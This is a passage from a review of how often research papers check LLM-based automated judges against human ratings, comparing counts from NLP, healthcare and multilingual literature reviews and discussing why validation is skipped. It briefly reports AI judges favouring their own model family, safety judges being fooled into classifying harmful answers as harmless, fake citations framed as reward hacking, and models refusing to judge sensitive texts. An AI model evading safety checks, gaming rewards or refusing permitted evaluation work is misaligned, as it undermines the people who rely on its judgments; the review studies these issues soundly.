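With other factors equal, a paper that used an automated judge was 28% more likely to include human evaluation than one that did not. If judges were simply replacing human evaluation, papers that used them would have been less likely to include it. Neither the conference nor any publication year before 2025 made a significant difference.

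The changing mix of tasks probably explains part of the overall decline in human evaluation. Question answering grew quickly, and its papers were about half as likely as others to include human evaluation. After adjusting for task and judge use, a 14% drop remains in 2025, although its confidence interval extends to no change.

The regression supports the claim that automated judges and human evaluation tend to appear in the same papers. This is narrower than Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the growth of judges does not mean they are replacing human evaluation. The regression records only whether a paper had any human evaluation, so it would miss a drop from 1,000 human-rated answers per paper to 50. Some authors may also have included human evaluation to check their judge, in which case judges could take over most of the scoring while the ratio stayed above 1. Although papers that use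 judges include human evaluation more often than those that don't, more than a third of them have none.

### An earlier count of highly cited work

*Awes, Laws, and Flaws From Today's LLM Research* (de Wynter, 2024), a broader review, shows a similar pattern up to mid-2024. It examined over 2,000 works from any field that cited the GPT-3 paper or the GPT-4 technical report, starting with the most cited. GPT-4o labelled them for features such as statistical tests, ethics sections and the type of evaluator.

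Among papers that claimed state-of-the-art results, the share using LLM evaluators rose by 15 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while the share using human evaluation changed by about one point. Papers that relied on LLM evaluators alone were extremely rare, and most combined them with automatic metrics or human raters. These findings fit the regression better than they fit a simple substitution of LLMs for human raters, but the review ends in June 2024, before the fall in human evaluation that Yang and colleagues found for 2025.

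The papers' conclusions also varied with their choice of evaluator. Claims that language models can reason were often based on LLM evaluators without human ones, while claims that they cannot were typically based on human evaluation alone. The judges may not have caused this difference, since researchers who study different questions may also prefer different methods. Still, the pattern suggests that a debated conclusion can depend on evaluators that nobody has compared with each other.

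De Wynter's review recorded which evaluators each paper used but not whether its authors had compared them, so it gives no validation rate. In 96 papers checked by hand, GPT-4o's labels for the use of LLM evaluators were correct 88.5% of the time (±7 points). The model tended to overlook relevant passages and frequently inserted text about downloading the film *The Nun II* from Reddit.

Selecting papers by citations may also distort the trend, because papers with LLM evaluators were cited at significantly different rates from other papers. De Wynter recommends treating results from a single LLM evaluator as unreliable unless the evaluator itself has been tested (a meta-evaluation), and applies this to the review's own use of GPT-4o.

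### The human side of the comparison

The value of a validation depends on the quality of its human ratings. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) reviewed how papers on long-form generation describe their human evaluations. From 9,172 papers published at ACL, EMNLP and three regional conferences between 2023 and 2025, they used keywords and a vote among three language models to find 3,620 on long-form generation. Of these, 1,891 included human evaluation. Five annotators then coded 284 papers by hand, using a list of 37 questions.

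The yearly totals from Mei and colleagues give a partial check on the decline in human evaluation. Human evaluation appeared in 61% of long-form papers in 2023, 66% in 2024 and 43% in 2025. The 2025 figure matches the count by Yang and colleagues, although the two teams used different filters and definitions. The agreement is encouraging, but the counts are not independent, because they cover some of the same conferences and both relied on language models to filter papers. When people read a sample of 356 papers that had passed Mei and colleagues' filters, they found that 72 did not belong.

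Half of the 284 hand-coded papers used an automated judge. The review included only papers with human evaluation, so it cannot show how many papers use a judge without human annotators. It does record whether the judge and the annotators assessed the same criteria, which is necessary for validation but not sufficient. According to a language model's labels for the larger set, they shared criteria in 4% of the EMNLP papers from 2023, 30% of those from 2024 and 12% of those from 2025.

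Mei and colleagues say that human ratings are increasingly used to check judges, but these numbers rise and then fall, and the labels behind them are unreliable. In a test on 125 hand-coded papers, the model was right 76% of the time, just above the 75% the team required to report a result. If 24% of the labels are wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 12% to 36% when the observed share is 12%, and from 6% to 54% when it is 30%.

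The hand-coded papers suggest that the model missed many cases. In 20% of the hand-coded papers that used a judge, the judge scored criteria that the annotators did not. If the judge and annotators shared criteria in the other 80%, those papers would make up about 40% of all the hand-coded papers, well above the model's figures for EMNLP in any year. The hand-coded sample has no EMNLP papers from 2025, so it can't show whether the fall that year was real.

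The findings on human evaluations are firmer because they come from the hand-coded papers. Mei and colleagues listed 20 details that a paper should normally report and gave credit for any information, however brief. The median paper reported 7. Annotator guidelines appeared in 52% of papers, and 46% reported a measure of agreement between human annotators. The number of annotators was missing from 23% and the number of rated samples from 15%. Where papers gave these numbers, the medians were three annotators and 170 samples, and the number of samples ranged from 10 to 23,040. No paper used a power analysis, which calculates how many samples a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

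Reporting was not obviously better in the papers that used human ratings to test a judge. A paper can therefore count as one of the 254 that validated a judge even if readers cannot tell who the human raters were, what instructions they had, or how often they agreed with each other.

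## Counts from medicine and multilingual research

Yang and colleagues' rate of 37.4% comes from general language-processing conferences. Three reviews from 2026, two of healthcare research and one of multilingual research, report much higher figures, up to about 70%. The figures differ largely because the reviewers counted different things in different kinds of paper.

### Human experts in 49 healthcare studies

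Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, looked for studies in which a language model evaluates something in a medical setting. They excluded studies that evaluated a language model without using one as the evaluator. They searched six databases for publications from January 2020 to January 2026 that combined terms for language models with terms for evaluation. Removing duplicates left 11,727 records, and keyword filters cut these to 721, which two reviewers screened by title and abstract. They kept 33 studies and added 16 from citations, preprints and conference proceedings.

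Li and colleagues found that 36 of the 49 studies involved human experts and 13 (26.5%) did not. The 36 studies had a median of three experts. Twenty-one of them had between one and four, and five had at least 20, including the medical benchmarks HealthBench (262 physicians) and MedHELM (49 clinicians).

Li and colleagues' table of individual studies lists zero experts for five of the 13 studies without experts and gives no number for the other eight. Some of those eight may have compared the judge with people. One of them, a 2024 paper by Raju and colleagues, also appears in the multilingual review, where the reviewers classed it as validated because it compares the judges' ranking of chatbots with Chatbot Arena's human votes.

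The two reviews also disagree about what that paper found. The healthcare table lists 84.44% as the paper's agreement figure, while the multilingual review gives the same number as a measure of how well the judges could tell chatbots apart.

Nor does the involvement of experts mean that they validated the judge. Li and colleagues describe three forms of involvement:

- Experts create a reference standard by writing or annotating model outputs.
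- Experts rate the same outputs as the judge.
- Experts look over a sample of the judge's verdicts afterwards, without comparing them item by item with their own.

Human annotations validate a judge only if people rate the same outputs as the judge and the researchers compare the two sets of ratings. If a doctor instead writes a reference answer to a question and the judge compares a chatbot's answer with it, nobody has checked how well the judge makes that comparison. The judge might accept an answer that names the right drug at ten times the right dose.

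Li and colleagues rank the three forms differently. They consider a reference standard the strongest because it gives an independent point of comparison, and direct rating weaker because it mixes the judge's reliability with the difficulty of the task. That mixing is a good reason to report human–human agreement alongside the judge's, but a reference answer is still not a test of the judge.

One study in the table used a judge to help train a model for Vietnamese health communication. Its two experts worked on the data, but neither assessed the judge. The study appears to be one of the 36 with human involvement, since the totals add up only if it or the paper by Raju and colleagues is included.

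Li and colleagues don't report how many of the 36 used each form, but their table allows a rough estimate. It gives both a number of experts and a figure for agreement, correlation or error for 30 of the 49 studies (61%). The real number of validated judges could be lower, because the table doesn't always show what the figure compares, or higher, because three of the studies without a stated number of experts also have such a figure.

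Thirty-six studies also reported no test for bias. This is a different group of 36, since MedHELM, for example, had experts and tested for bias. Three studies tested whether the order of the answers affected the verdict, two whether the judge favoured its own model family, and one whether it favoured long answers. None tested whether the judge's performance was stable over time. Researchers can test for order effects by swapping the answers and running the judge again, so a shortage of doctors doesn't explain why so few tested for them.

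The test for self-preference is especially relevant here, because 36 of the 49 studies used a GPT model as a judge and 27 used only GPT judges. Li and colleagues warn that a GPT judge may overlook errors in text by another GPT model because both lack the same medical knowledge. Comparing the judge with doctors could reveal the missed errors.

Only 20% of the studies reported the version of the judge model. Without it, other researchers can't show that they are using the same judge, so they may find it hard to reuse a study's comparison with human annotators.

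### A validation field without a total

The other healthcare review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, is larger, with 134 studies. Its reviewers searched titles and abstracts in five databases from January 2023 to February 2026 for phrases such as "LLM as a judge" or "GPT as a judge". They started with 541 records, many of them duplicates, and read 157 papers in full.

The review recorded 18 fields for each of its 134 studies, including a yes-or-no field for whether the study compared its judge directly with ratings by human experts. The share of studies marked "yes" would be the validation rate for medical research that uses judges, but the review does not report it. The abstract describes how well judges matched experts "among studies reporting human validation", without giving the number of such studies.

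The review reports raw agreement between judges and experts for 13 studies, Cohen's kappa for 10 and a correlation for 13. At least one study is in two of these groups, so together they contain at most 35 of the 134 studies, or 26%. The share that validated their judges could be well above 26%, because other studies compared judges with experts using measures such as accuracy.

The two healthcare reviews also found rather different sets of papers. Li and colleagues' 49 studies include 13 from before 2025, while the other review's 134 include only seven. The search terms are a likely reason, because many researchers who used a language model as an evaluator in 2023 or 2024 probably didn't call it a judge, and a search for that term would miss their papers.

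### Which languages researchers check

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* covers the ACL Anthology as it stood in November 2025. The reviewers searched titles and abstracts for terms related to language models and judging, and found 650 papers. Only 49 of these also contained a term such as "multilingual" or "low-resource", which describes languages with little data for building language technology. The reviewers read the 49 and dropped 16, for reasons such as using a language model to label raw text instead of evaluating another system's output.

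Of the remaining 33 papers, 23 (70%) compared the judge with human verdicts or existing benchmark labels in at least one language. Two checked only the judge's consistency, and eight made no check, though the review's appendix classes one of those eight as a consistency check.

A consistency check can still reveal a problem. In one of the two papers, by Devine, GPT-4 ranked the same chatbot answers five times with the order shuffled. Only 8.4% of the answers it put first kept that rank in all five trials.

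The reviewers argue that 70% gives too favourable a picture, because the main problem is which languages researchers check. They cite a 2024 paper in which Mendonca and colleagues built a judge of dialogue coherence for English, French, German, Italian and Chinese. The paper counts as one of the 23, although it compared the judge with human ratings only in English, where a set of rated dialogues already existed. Even in English, the judge did worse than GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on these ratings, so its quality in the other four languages was far from certain.

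In a 2023 paper, Boughorbel and Hawasly translated MT-bench into Arabic and used GPT-4 as the judge. They did not compare its judgments with those of human annotators. Instead, they cited Zheng and colleagues' finding of about 85% agreement with people, which came from English answers and excluded ties.

Three of the eight unchecked papers used judges on low-resource languages:

- Duwal and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score text in Nepali. They justified this by citing earlier work on the multilingual abilities of language models.
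- Thakur and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o choose between answers in 18 languages, including Telugu, Swahili and Yorùbá. They treated its choices as correct labels and trained a cheaper model to reproduce them.
- Okewunmi and colleagues (2025) had three models score answers to questions in Yorùbá and did not compare the scores with human ones.

The cheaper model in the second paper ranked systems much as GPT-4o did, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.909. This shows that it learned to imitate GPT-4o, and it would also have learned any mistakes GPT-4o makes in Yorùbá.

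These gaps matter because a judge can be less reliable in some languages than in others. Two papers in the review that did compare judges with people found more disagreement or overly generous scores in certain lower-resource languages. Annotators for these languages may also be the hardest to recruit, which makes using a judge more tempting.

The reviewers conclude that validation "is still mostly done for English only". Their own appendix doesn't support this. It records which languages each check covered, and counting its entries gives these totals:

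| Check of the judge | Papers with a low-resource language | Other papers |
|---|---|---|
| Human or benchmark labels in every language studied | 10 | 5 |
| Human or benchmark labels in some languages, or only English | 3 | 2 |
| Human or benchmark labels, languages not specified | 2 | 1 |
| Consistency only | 1 | 1 |
| None | 3 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **14** |

Of the 23 papers that validated their judge, 15 did so in every language they studied and two are listed as English-only. Validation was more common among papers with a low-resource language (15 of 19, or 79%) than among those without one (8 of 14, or 57%). These numbers are small, and three of the five unchecked papers in the last column used the same judge for the same task, writing replies to hate speech. Still, the counts provide no evidence that researchers who study low-resource languages skip validation more often than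 others.

The argument is stronger for languages than for papers. The three papers in the second row that include low-resource languages are among the broadest, covering 22, 30 and 37 languages. Each counts as one validated paper, no matter how many languages its authors left unchecked. Counting every combination of judge and language would probably give a validation rate well below 70%.

A paper also counts as validated if the judge did badly, including in Yang and colleagues' count. In the 37-language paper, by Sitaram and colleagues, GPT-4o's kappa with human raters was 0.03 for summary quality, barely better than chance.

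### Why the results range from under 8% to 70%

The counts differ most in their denominators. The 7.6% from Yang and colleagues is a share of all the language-generation papers they counted, most of which used no judge. The healthcare and multilingual reviews include only papers that used one, so the comparable figure from Yang and colleagues is 37.4%. Changing the denominator closes almost half of the gap between 7.6% and 70%.

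Some of the remaining difference comes from how each review defines validation. Yang and colleagues counted a study only if it compared the judge with humans on the same outputs and reported a figure. Li and colleagues counted any expert involvement, which gives 73%. That share falls to about 61% if a study must also report a figure for agreement, correlation or error. In the multilingual review, 70% of papers checked at least one language, but only 45% are recorded as having checked all of their languages.

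Yang and colleagues may also have missed papers that tested a judge against existing human ratings. Mendonca and colleagues' English check used such ratings, and the multilingual review counts it as validation.

The way reviewers find papers probably matters too. Yang and colleagues used models to classify the full texts of papers from four conferences, and classed about 1,980 as using a judge. The multilingual review's search for terms about language models and judging covered the whole ACL Anthology, which includes those conferences and hundreds of workshops, but it matched only 650 papers. Even allowing for errors in both numbers, most papers that use a judge apparently don't mention it in the title or abstract.

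Authors are more likely to mention an automated judge in a title or abstract if the judge is the subject of the paper. Anyone who proposes a new judge has to show that it works, usually by comparing its judgments with those of people. But a paper that uses GPT-4o to score a new summarization system may mention the judge only in the methods section. A search of titles and abstracts therefore tends to find the papers most likely to include validation.

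The multilingual papers fit this explanation. Several that validated their judges were mainly about building or testing an evaluator, including the dialogue judge paper and a comparison of judges for systems that look up documents before answering. The eight that did not validate mostly used the judge as a tool in other research, such as training a Nepali model or generating Arabic short stories.

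Li and colleagues' keyword filters may have had a similar effect. Of the 721 records they screened, 422 were included because they matched terms such as "inter-rater agreement" and "annotator agreement" combined with terms for AI. Studies whose records contain such words are more likely than most to have compared raters. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the final 49 studies came from this group, so the size of the effect is unknown. They also point out that some medical AI systems contain "hidden judges", such as safety filters that nobody describes as judges, and none of the 49 studies audited one.

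Reviewers' quality standards can also favour papers about judges. In *From Code to Courtroom*, He, Shi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of judges in software engineering. They searched only titles, then followed references and citations. They also assessed whether each study contributed something to the field, such as a new judge, a benchmark or insight into how well judges perform. A paper that used a judge only to score a new coding tool would have been less likely to qualify. A validation rate from such a set would therefore be weak evidence of how often ordinary users of judges validate them.

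The higher rates come from smaller sets of papers in which the judge was usually prominent. They are also less precise, since a single paper changes the multilingual figure by three percentage points. They are therefore no reason to revise the 37.4% for language-generation research.

The table brings the counts together. The 61% and 45% are tallies from the reviews' own tables of individual papers.

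| Study | Corpus | What counts | Denominator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Language-generation papers at four conferences, 2020–2025 | Comparison on the same outputs, with a reported figure | 3,334 papers, with or without a judge | 254 (7.6%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Same | Same | 679 papers using a judge | 254 (37.4%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Same | Same | 433 papers using a judge and human evaluation | 254 (58.7%) |
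| Li and colleagues | Healthcare studies, 2023 to January 2026 | Any involvement of human experts | 49 studies using a judge | 36 (73%) |
| Li and colleagues | Same | Stated number of experts and a figure for agreement, correlation or error | 49 studies using a judge | 30 (61%) |
| *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* | Healthcare studies, 2024 to February 2026 | Direct comparison with expert ratings | 134 studies using a judge | Not reported |
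| *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* | Multilingual and low-resource papers in the ACL Anthology, to November 2025 | Comparison with human or benchmark labels in at least one language | 33 papers using a judge | 23 (70%) |
| *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* | Same | The same comparison in every language studied | 33 papers using a judge | 15 (45%) |

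## Why the check is skipped

Yang and colleagues counted 425 language-generation papers that used an automated judge without validating it. Of these, 246 had no human evaluation, which the cost of annotation might explain. Cost is a poor explanation for the missing validation in the other 179, which already included human ratings. Yang and colleagues found that in 76.3% of those 179 papers, the judge and the annotators rated at least one of the same criteria.

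### Human ratings that nobody compared

About 137 papers, a third of those that did not validate their judge, had ratings from both people and the judge. If both rated the same outputs, the authors could have calculated agreement in minutes. In some papers, people and the judge may have rated different outputs, which Yang and colleagues also coded as no validation. Those authors could have run the judge on the outputs people had rated. Chiang and Lee, for example, paid less than $5 to have a model rate 200 stories.

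The true number is probably lower. If the model missed comparisons as often as it did in the hand-checked sample, about 40 of the 179 papers did compare the judge with the annotators. The model that matched criteria was also given only their names, so it could count "relevance" as shared even if the judge and the annotators defined it differently. After allowing for both problems, roughly a hundred papers could apparently have reported a comparison and did not.

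Some authors may have treated the two evaluations as separate results. If the judge and the annotators both rate a new system higher, authors can present this as two findings in the system's favour without checking whether the two agreed on individual outputs. Others may have reported selectively, leaving out the comparison because it showed poor agreement.

Selective reporting is a known problem elsewhere in machine learning. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (2024) examined a random sample of articles that use machine learning to solve partial differential equations. *Differentiable Programming for Computational Plasma Physics* (2024) reports that, of the 232 abstracts in that sample that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only negative ones. *Reproducibility in Machine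 Learning-based Research* (2024) describes researchers who report only the best of many test runs. An author whose main results depend on an automated judge has a similar reason not to publish low agreement with human annotators, such as a kappa of 0.2.

None of this is direct evidence about judges, and some authors do publish poor agreement. Among the papers that people read for Yang and colleagues, 70 included validation, and their median correlations for fluency and coherence were near or below 0.4. But we cannot tell from published figures how many others went unpublished. Yang and colleagues recorded what papers reported and did not ask authors for their reasons, so we cannot tell from their data whether comparisons are missing because of selective reporting, oversight or something else. Where authors have released ratings for individual outputs, other researchers could calculate the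 missing figures and see whether they are lower than the published ones.

### Cost, delay and scarce raters

There is good evidence that human evaluation is slow and expensive. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) cites a study by Croxford and colleagues in which an automated judge cut evaluation time for clinical documents by 96% compared with experts. However, such savings come from not having people rate every item, and validating a judge requires them to rate only a sample. At the rate Chiang and Lee paid, three English teachers could rate 200 stories for $420.

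Simple judgments can cost much less. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students each checked whether 3,600 model answers matched known correct answers. Each student spent about six hours, or about six seconds per answer, and received a $75 gift card. The 10,800 labels cost $225 in total, which most authors could afford.

Validation is harder when it requires expert judgment. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), on an AI coach for dental hygiene students, explains that faculty can rarely evaluate all the data needed to train a model. It also points out that a judge can go out of date within months. Validating a new judge takes more work, but researchers can often reuse the human labels by having it score the same outputs. The dental study saves expert time by screening judges for usable scores, consistency with other judges and bias towards their own model family before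 experts check them.

The evidence is mixed on whether researchers skip validation because qualified raters are scarce. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* argues that human reference data are scarcest in the languages where judges are weakest. Yet in its sample, papers that included low-resource languages validated their judges more often than other papers did. In healthcare, where experts are expensive, Li and colleagues found a median of only two human evaluators across all 49 studies. Small panels are evidently possible, though they give a less certain reference.

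Researchers who can't find raters can also use objective measures instead of a judge. The multilingual reviewers found two papers that deliberately did this. One cited judges' preference for their own outputs, and the other cited judges' low reliability in low-resource languages.

### Cited validation

Some authors skip the check and cite another study's instead. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) used GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to judge simulated job interviews. It cites a 2024 study by Duan and colleagues in which an older model, GPT-4, was consistent with human evaluators on dialogue quality only 65.74% of the time. It says the newer models could be assumed to do better, but acknowledges that no follow-up experiment had confirmed this.

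Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, say that researchers frequently assume earlier studies have validated judges and that the results transfer to new tasks. Clear examples include the Arabic version of MT-bench, for which researchers relied on the English agreement figure of over 80%. But nobody has counted how many of the 425 papers justify their judge this way.

Earlier findings of agreement can also lead researchers to run a new test. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025) cites findings that automated judges often agree with human annotators more than the annotators agree with each other, and tests whether this holds for judging how sensitive a text is.

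### Agreement between judges as a substitute

Another substitute for human labels is a second judge. Its value depends on whether the judges make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied ten judges whose errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.21. The number of independent judges that would give as much information is approximately:

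n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation. With ten judges and a correlation of 0.21, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. In up to 28% of the study's comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

Choosing judges from different companies may not help much. In that study, the correlation was even stronger among the high-accuracy frontier models, including those from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and another kind of automated judge made correlated errors and agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

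How far agreement between judges overstates their agreement with humans varies by task. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow research integrity norms, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.942 and with the majority verdict of three human annotators at 0.857 and 0.868, respectively. The overstatement was slight, but measuring it required a human audit of 1,000 responses.

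*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had a worse result on European Court of Human Rights cases. On comprehensiveness, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 between the judges and 0.09 between the human annotators. Each judge's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33, a problem that the judges' agreement with each other did not reveal. The correlations may be weak partly because the three annotators barely agreed, which makes their average a noisy reference.

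Agreement between judges probably explains skipped validation in few papers. Only two of the 33 multilingual papers relied on consistency checks alone, and 15 used judges from a single model family.

### Ease of use, reviewers and distrust of human ratings

In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni and colleagues argue that automated judges remove "good friction", the work of defining what an evaluation measures and testing whether it measures that. A researcher who hires annotators has to write instructions they can follow, and confused annotators may ask questions. A language model will return a score for almost any prompt, however vague.

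This is mainly an argument, but some interviews support it indirectly. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who build products with language models. Fourteen said they worked out what to measure from user feedback, their own observations and discussions with experts or colleagues. This process turned "useful" into "saves money or improves quality". A team that sends its outputs straight to an automated judge could miss the step of working out what to measure.

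Vague measurement is older than LLM judges. Two annotators for Yang and colleagues looked at 183 uses of automatic metrics in 50 papers, and agreed in only 21% of cases that the paper stated what the metric was measuring. Human evaluation doesn't guarantee clear definitions either, since only about half of the papers that Mei and colleagues coded by hand described their annotator guidelines. LLM judges may have made it easier for researchers to keep leaving their measurements undefined.

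Reviewers could make researchers less likely to skip validation by asking for it. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Zhou and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 61, most of them academics. In that study, 77% said they evaluated systems mainly to report results in papers. People with that motive have little reason to do a check that reviewers don't request. But *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that human validation may be the hardest of its guidelines for reviewers to assess, because they often have to evaluate conceptual arguments as well as numbers.

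There is little direct evidence that reviewers' demands change validation rates. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between conferences in the use of human evaluation, but they did not compare conferences that require validation with those that don't. Comparing validation rates before and after a conference introduced such a requirement would be more informative.

Some researchers may also skip the check because they distrust human ratings. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024) describes large differences in how researchers conduct human evaluations and doubts about whether others could repeat them. However, 71% of the participants in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted manual inspection more than automated methods. Among the 19 product builders, 15 consulted experts and only three used LLM judges. Neither group is a sample of researchers who skipped validation,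 but the results give no sign that distrust of human ratings is widespread enough to explain why the check is skipped.

Distrust of human annotators is also a weak reason to skip the check. If annotators disagree because their instructions are vague, the same instructions will be ambiguous for an automated judge too. Using an unvalidated judge would only hide this problem, which better instructions or more annotators would address.

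### Four assumptions behind the use of judges

In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni and colleagues read commonly cited papers to find the reasoning that had made automated judges popular. They identified four assumptions: that judges can stand in for people, are capable evaluators, scale, and are cost-effective. They did not count how many authors held each assumption.

The main evidence that judges can stand in for people is that their scores correlate with human ratings in public datasets. Chehbouni and colleagues call this convergent validity, meaning that a new measure agrees with an established one. They object that the human ratings may themselves be poor. They also cite Elangovan and colleagues, who found that correlations can look artificially high when annotators are uncertain.

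*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found that whether its five LLM judges could stand in for people depended on the criterion, even with the same questions and the same three human raters. On task quality, the average correlation between a judge and a person was 0.418, or 88% of the 0.474 between two people. On two subjective criteria, it was only 58% and 66% of the human level.

The assumption that models can judge a task well often rests on their ability to do it. Chehbouni and colleagues cite Kocmi and Federmann, who suggested that a model that can translate might also be able to tell good translations from bad ones. According to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), researchers often choose judges by how well they generate text or by their leaderboard rank. It cites one study that found a strong correlation between generating and judging ability, and another that found the two do not necessarily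 go together.

A capable model may also fail to apply the criterion it is given. Hu and colleagues, cited by Chehbouni and colleagues, found that judges often followed their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mixed up qualities such as fluency and relevance. Eiras and colleagues found that small changes to harmful answers led a safety judge to classify up to 100% of them as harmless. Newer models may be harder to fool, but a leaderboard rank does not show that they are.

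Judges can score far more outputs than people can, but scoring more outputs does not remove their tendency to favour outputs from their own model family. Li and colleagues (a different team from the healthcare reviewers) found that this bias gets worse when the model that generated the training data is closely related to the judge. Chehbouni and colleagues worry about what happens when developers use related models to write training data, give feedback during training and grade the result.

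Chehbouni and colleagues accept that automated judges are generally cheaper than people, but they compare the judges to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where researchers pay crowd workers for small tasks. Researchers once praised Mechanical Turk as cheap and scalable too, but later work found that its data quality had declined despite attention checks and screening. Chehbouni and colleagues use the comparison to warn about adopting a method for its price. It isn't evidence that the same will happen with judges.

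Low cost and scale are good reasons to use an automated judge, but they don't make its judgments accurate. To justify skipping validation, an author needs evidence that the judge agrees with human annotators on the criterion being judged.

### When skipping may be reasonable

The strongest reason to skip new annotation is that a public meta-evaluation, a dataset built to test evaluators, already covers the task. Yang and colleagues recommend that authors report how well their judge correlates with the human ratings in such a dataset, and collect new ratings only if none covers the criterion.

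Validating a judge on public data still requires authors to run their own judge on that data, with the same model and prompt. The data should also match the new study in language, type of output and range of quality. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that existing datasets mostly contain short outputs, so they provide little evidence of how well a judge handles long reports. It also describes a long-form dataset in which an LLM judge produced most of the reference labels, so agreement with those labels would partly measure how similar the two judges are. Even human labels can be a poor test if the judge was trained on them, a risk that Chehbouni and colleagues say researchers have not yet thoroughly investigated.

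Validation also seems less necessary when a rule can almost decide whether an answer is correct. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, the judge only had to compare each answer with a known correct one, and it agreed strongly with the student annotators. But researchers need a judge only when a program can't settle every case, and they then have to show that the judge handles the cases that need interpretation, including rare failures.

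*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) shows how an apparently simple task, checking whether citations written by language models refer to real publications, can go wrong. Adding a judge to an automatic checker raised accuracy from 46% to 96%, but a judge that called every citation real could have scored just as high. The study therefore included a second sample with more fabricated citations. The system caught 57 of the 73 citations that the author had labelled as fabricated (78%).

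The checker made some of the errors. When the judge overruled it and accepted a citation, the judge was right in 43 of 45 cases. But only 12 of 20 citations that the checker had accepted without sending them to the judge were labelled correctly. One person provided all the human labels, so these results can't be compared with agreement between humans. Still, the second sample revealed failures that the 96% figure did not reflect.

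A third defence is that judges already agree with people as well as people agree with each other. This is sometimes true. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, the judge agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other on all three criteria. For the structure of a proposed law, scored on five levels, the judge had a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the experts' combined labels, while pairs of experts had kappas of 0.74 to 0.90. The judge also agreed with each of the five experts individually, with kappas of 0.66 to 0.88, so the result did not depend on one lenient rater.

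Authors who use this defence need a fair comparison. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge's scores for 198 answers correlated with the average of three human ratings at 0.557 for technicality and 0.423 for helpfulness. Both figures were higher than the agreement between individual annotators, which the paper attributes to averaging the human ratings. Matching the human level is also an easy standard to meet if people barely agree.

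A good result in one study does not show that automated judges match human annotators on every task. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* found moderate to strong agreement with experts in many settings, but agreement varied substantially between tasks, rubrics and models. Researchers who claim that a judge is as good as another annotator on a new criterion need at least two people to rate some of the same outputs, so citing earlier results does not remove the need for human evaluation.

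## Does agreement found on one task hold on another? Evidence from 2024 to 2026

Tests since 2024 show that a judge which matched people in one study often fails to match them in the next, although authors who rely on cited validation assume that it will. The same model can match annotators about as well as they match each other on one dataset and do no better than chance on another. Agreement also varies with the criterion, the choice of annotators, and whether a person or a machine wrote the text.

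### Twenty datasets, eleven models

*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test. It compares verdicts from 11 models with human annotations in JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 existing datasets containing more than 70,000 annotated items. The researchers prompted the models with the annotators' original instructions where these were available, which avoids the mismatched prompts that Chehbouni and colleagues found in later uses of SummEval.

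Bavaresco and colleagues measured agreement with kappa for labels and Spearman's coefficient for scores. GPT-4o had the highest average correlation (0.50) and shared the highest average kappa (0.28), but its results on individual datasets varied enormously:

| Dataset | What is judged | Measure | GPT-4o | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, natural | Following instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | – |
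| LLMBar, adversarial | Following instructions | Kappa | 0.58 | – |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Topical-Chat | Chatbot replies (labels) | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |
| ROSCOE-GSM8K | Reasoning in maths solutions | Spearman | 0.82 | – |
| Recipe generation | Quality of recipes | Spearman | 0.78 | 0.65 |
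| NewsRoom | Quality of summaries | Spearman | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| WMT 2020, English–German | Translation quality | Spearman | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2023, English–German | Translation quality | Spearman | 0.22 | – |

The human baseline is the agreement between one annotator and the combined verdict of all annotators. GPT-4o came close to this baseline on QAGS and NewsRoom and exceeded it on recipes, so the evidence in its favour is good for those tasks. On Topical-Chat labels, its agreement with the annotators was near chance, although they agreed fairly well with each other, so the difficulty of the task can't explain the failure.

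Safety was among the worst areas. Models sometimes refused to judge a sensitive text or wrote an explanation instead of a label, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced these invalid answers with random ones. But random answers pull kappa towards zero, so they don't explain a value of −0.24. DICES-990 is a weak reference because its annotators agreed poorly with one another. Even so, a paper on chatbot safety could not cite GPT-4o's results on maths or recipes to support using it as a judge.

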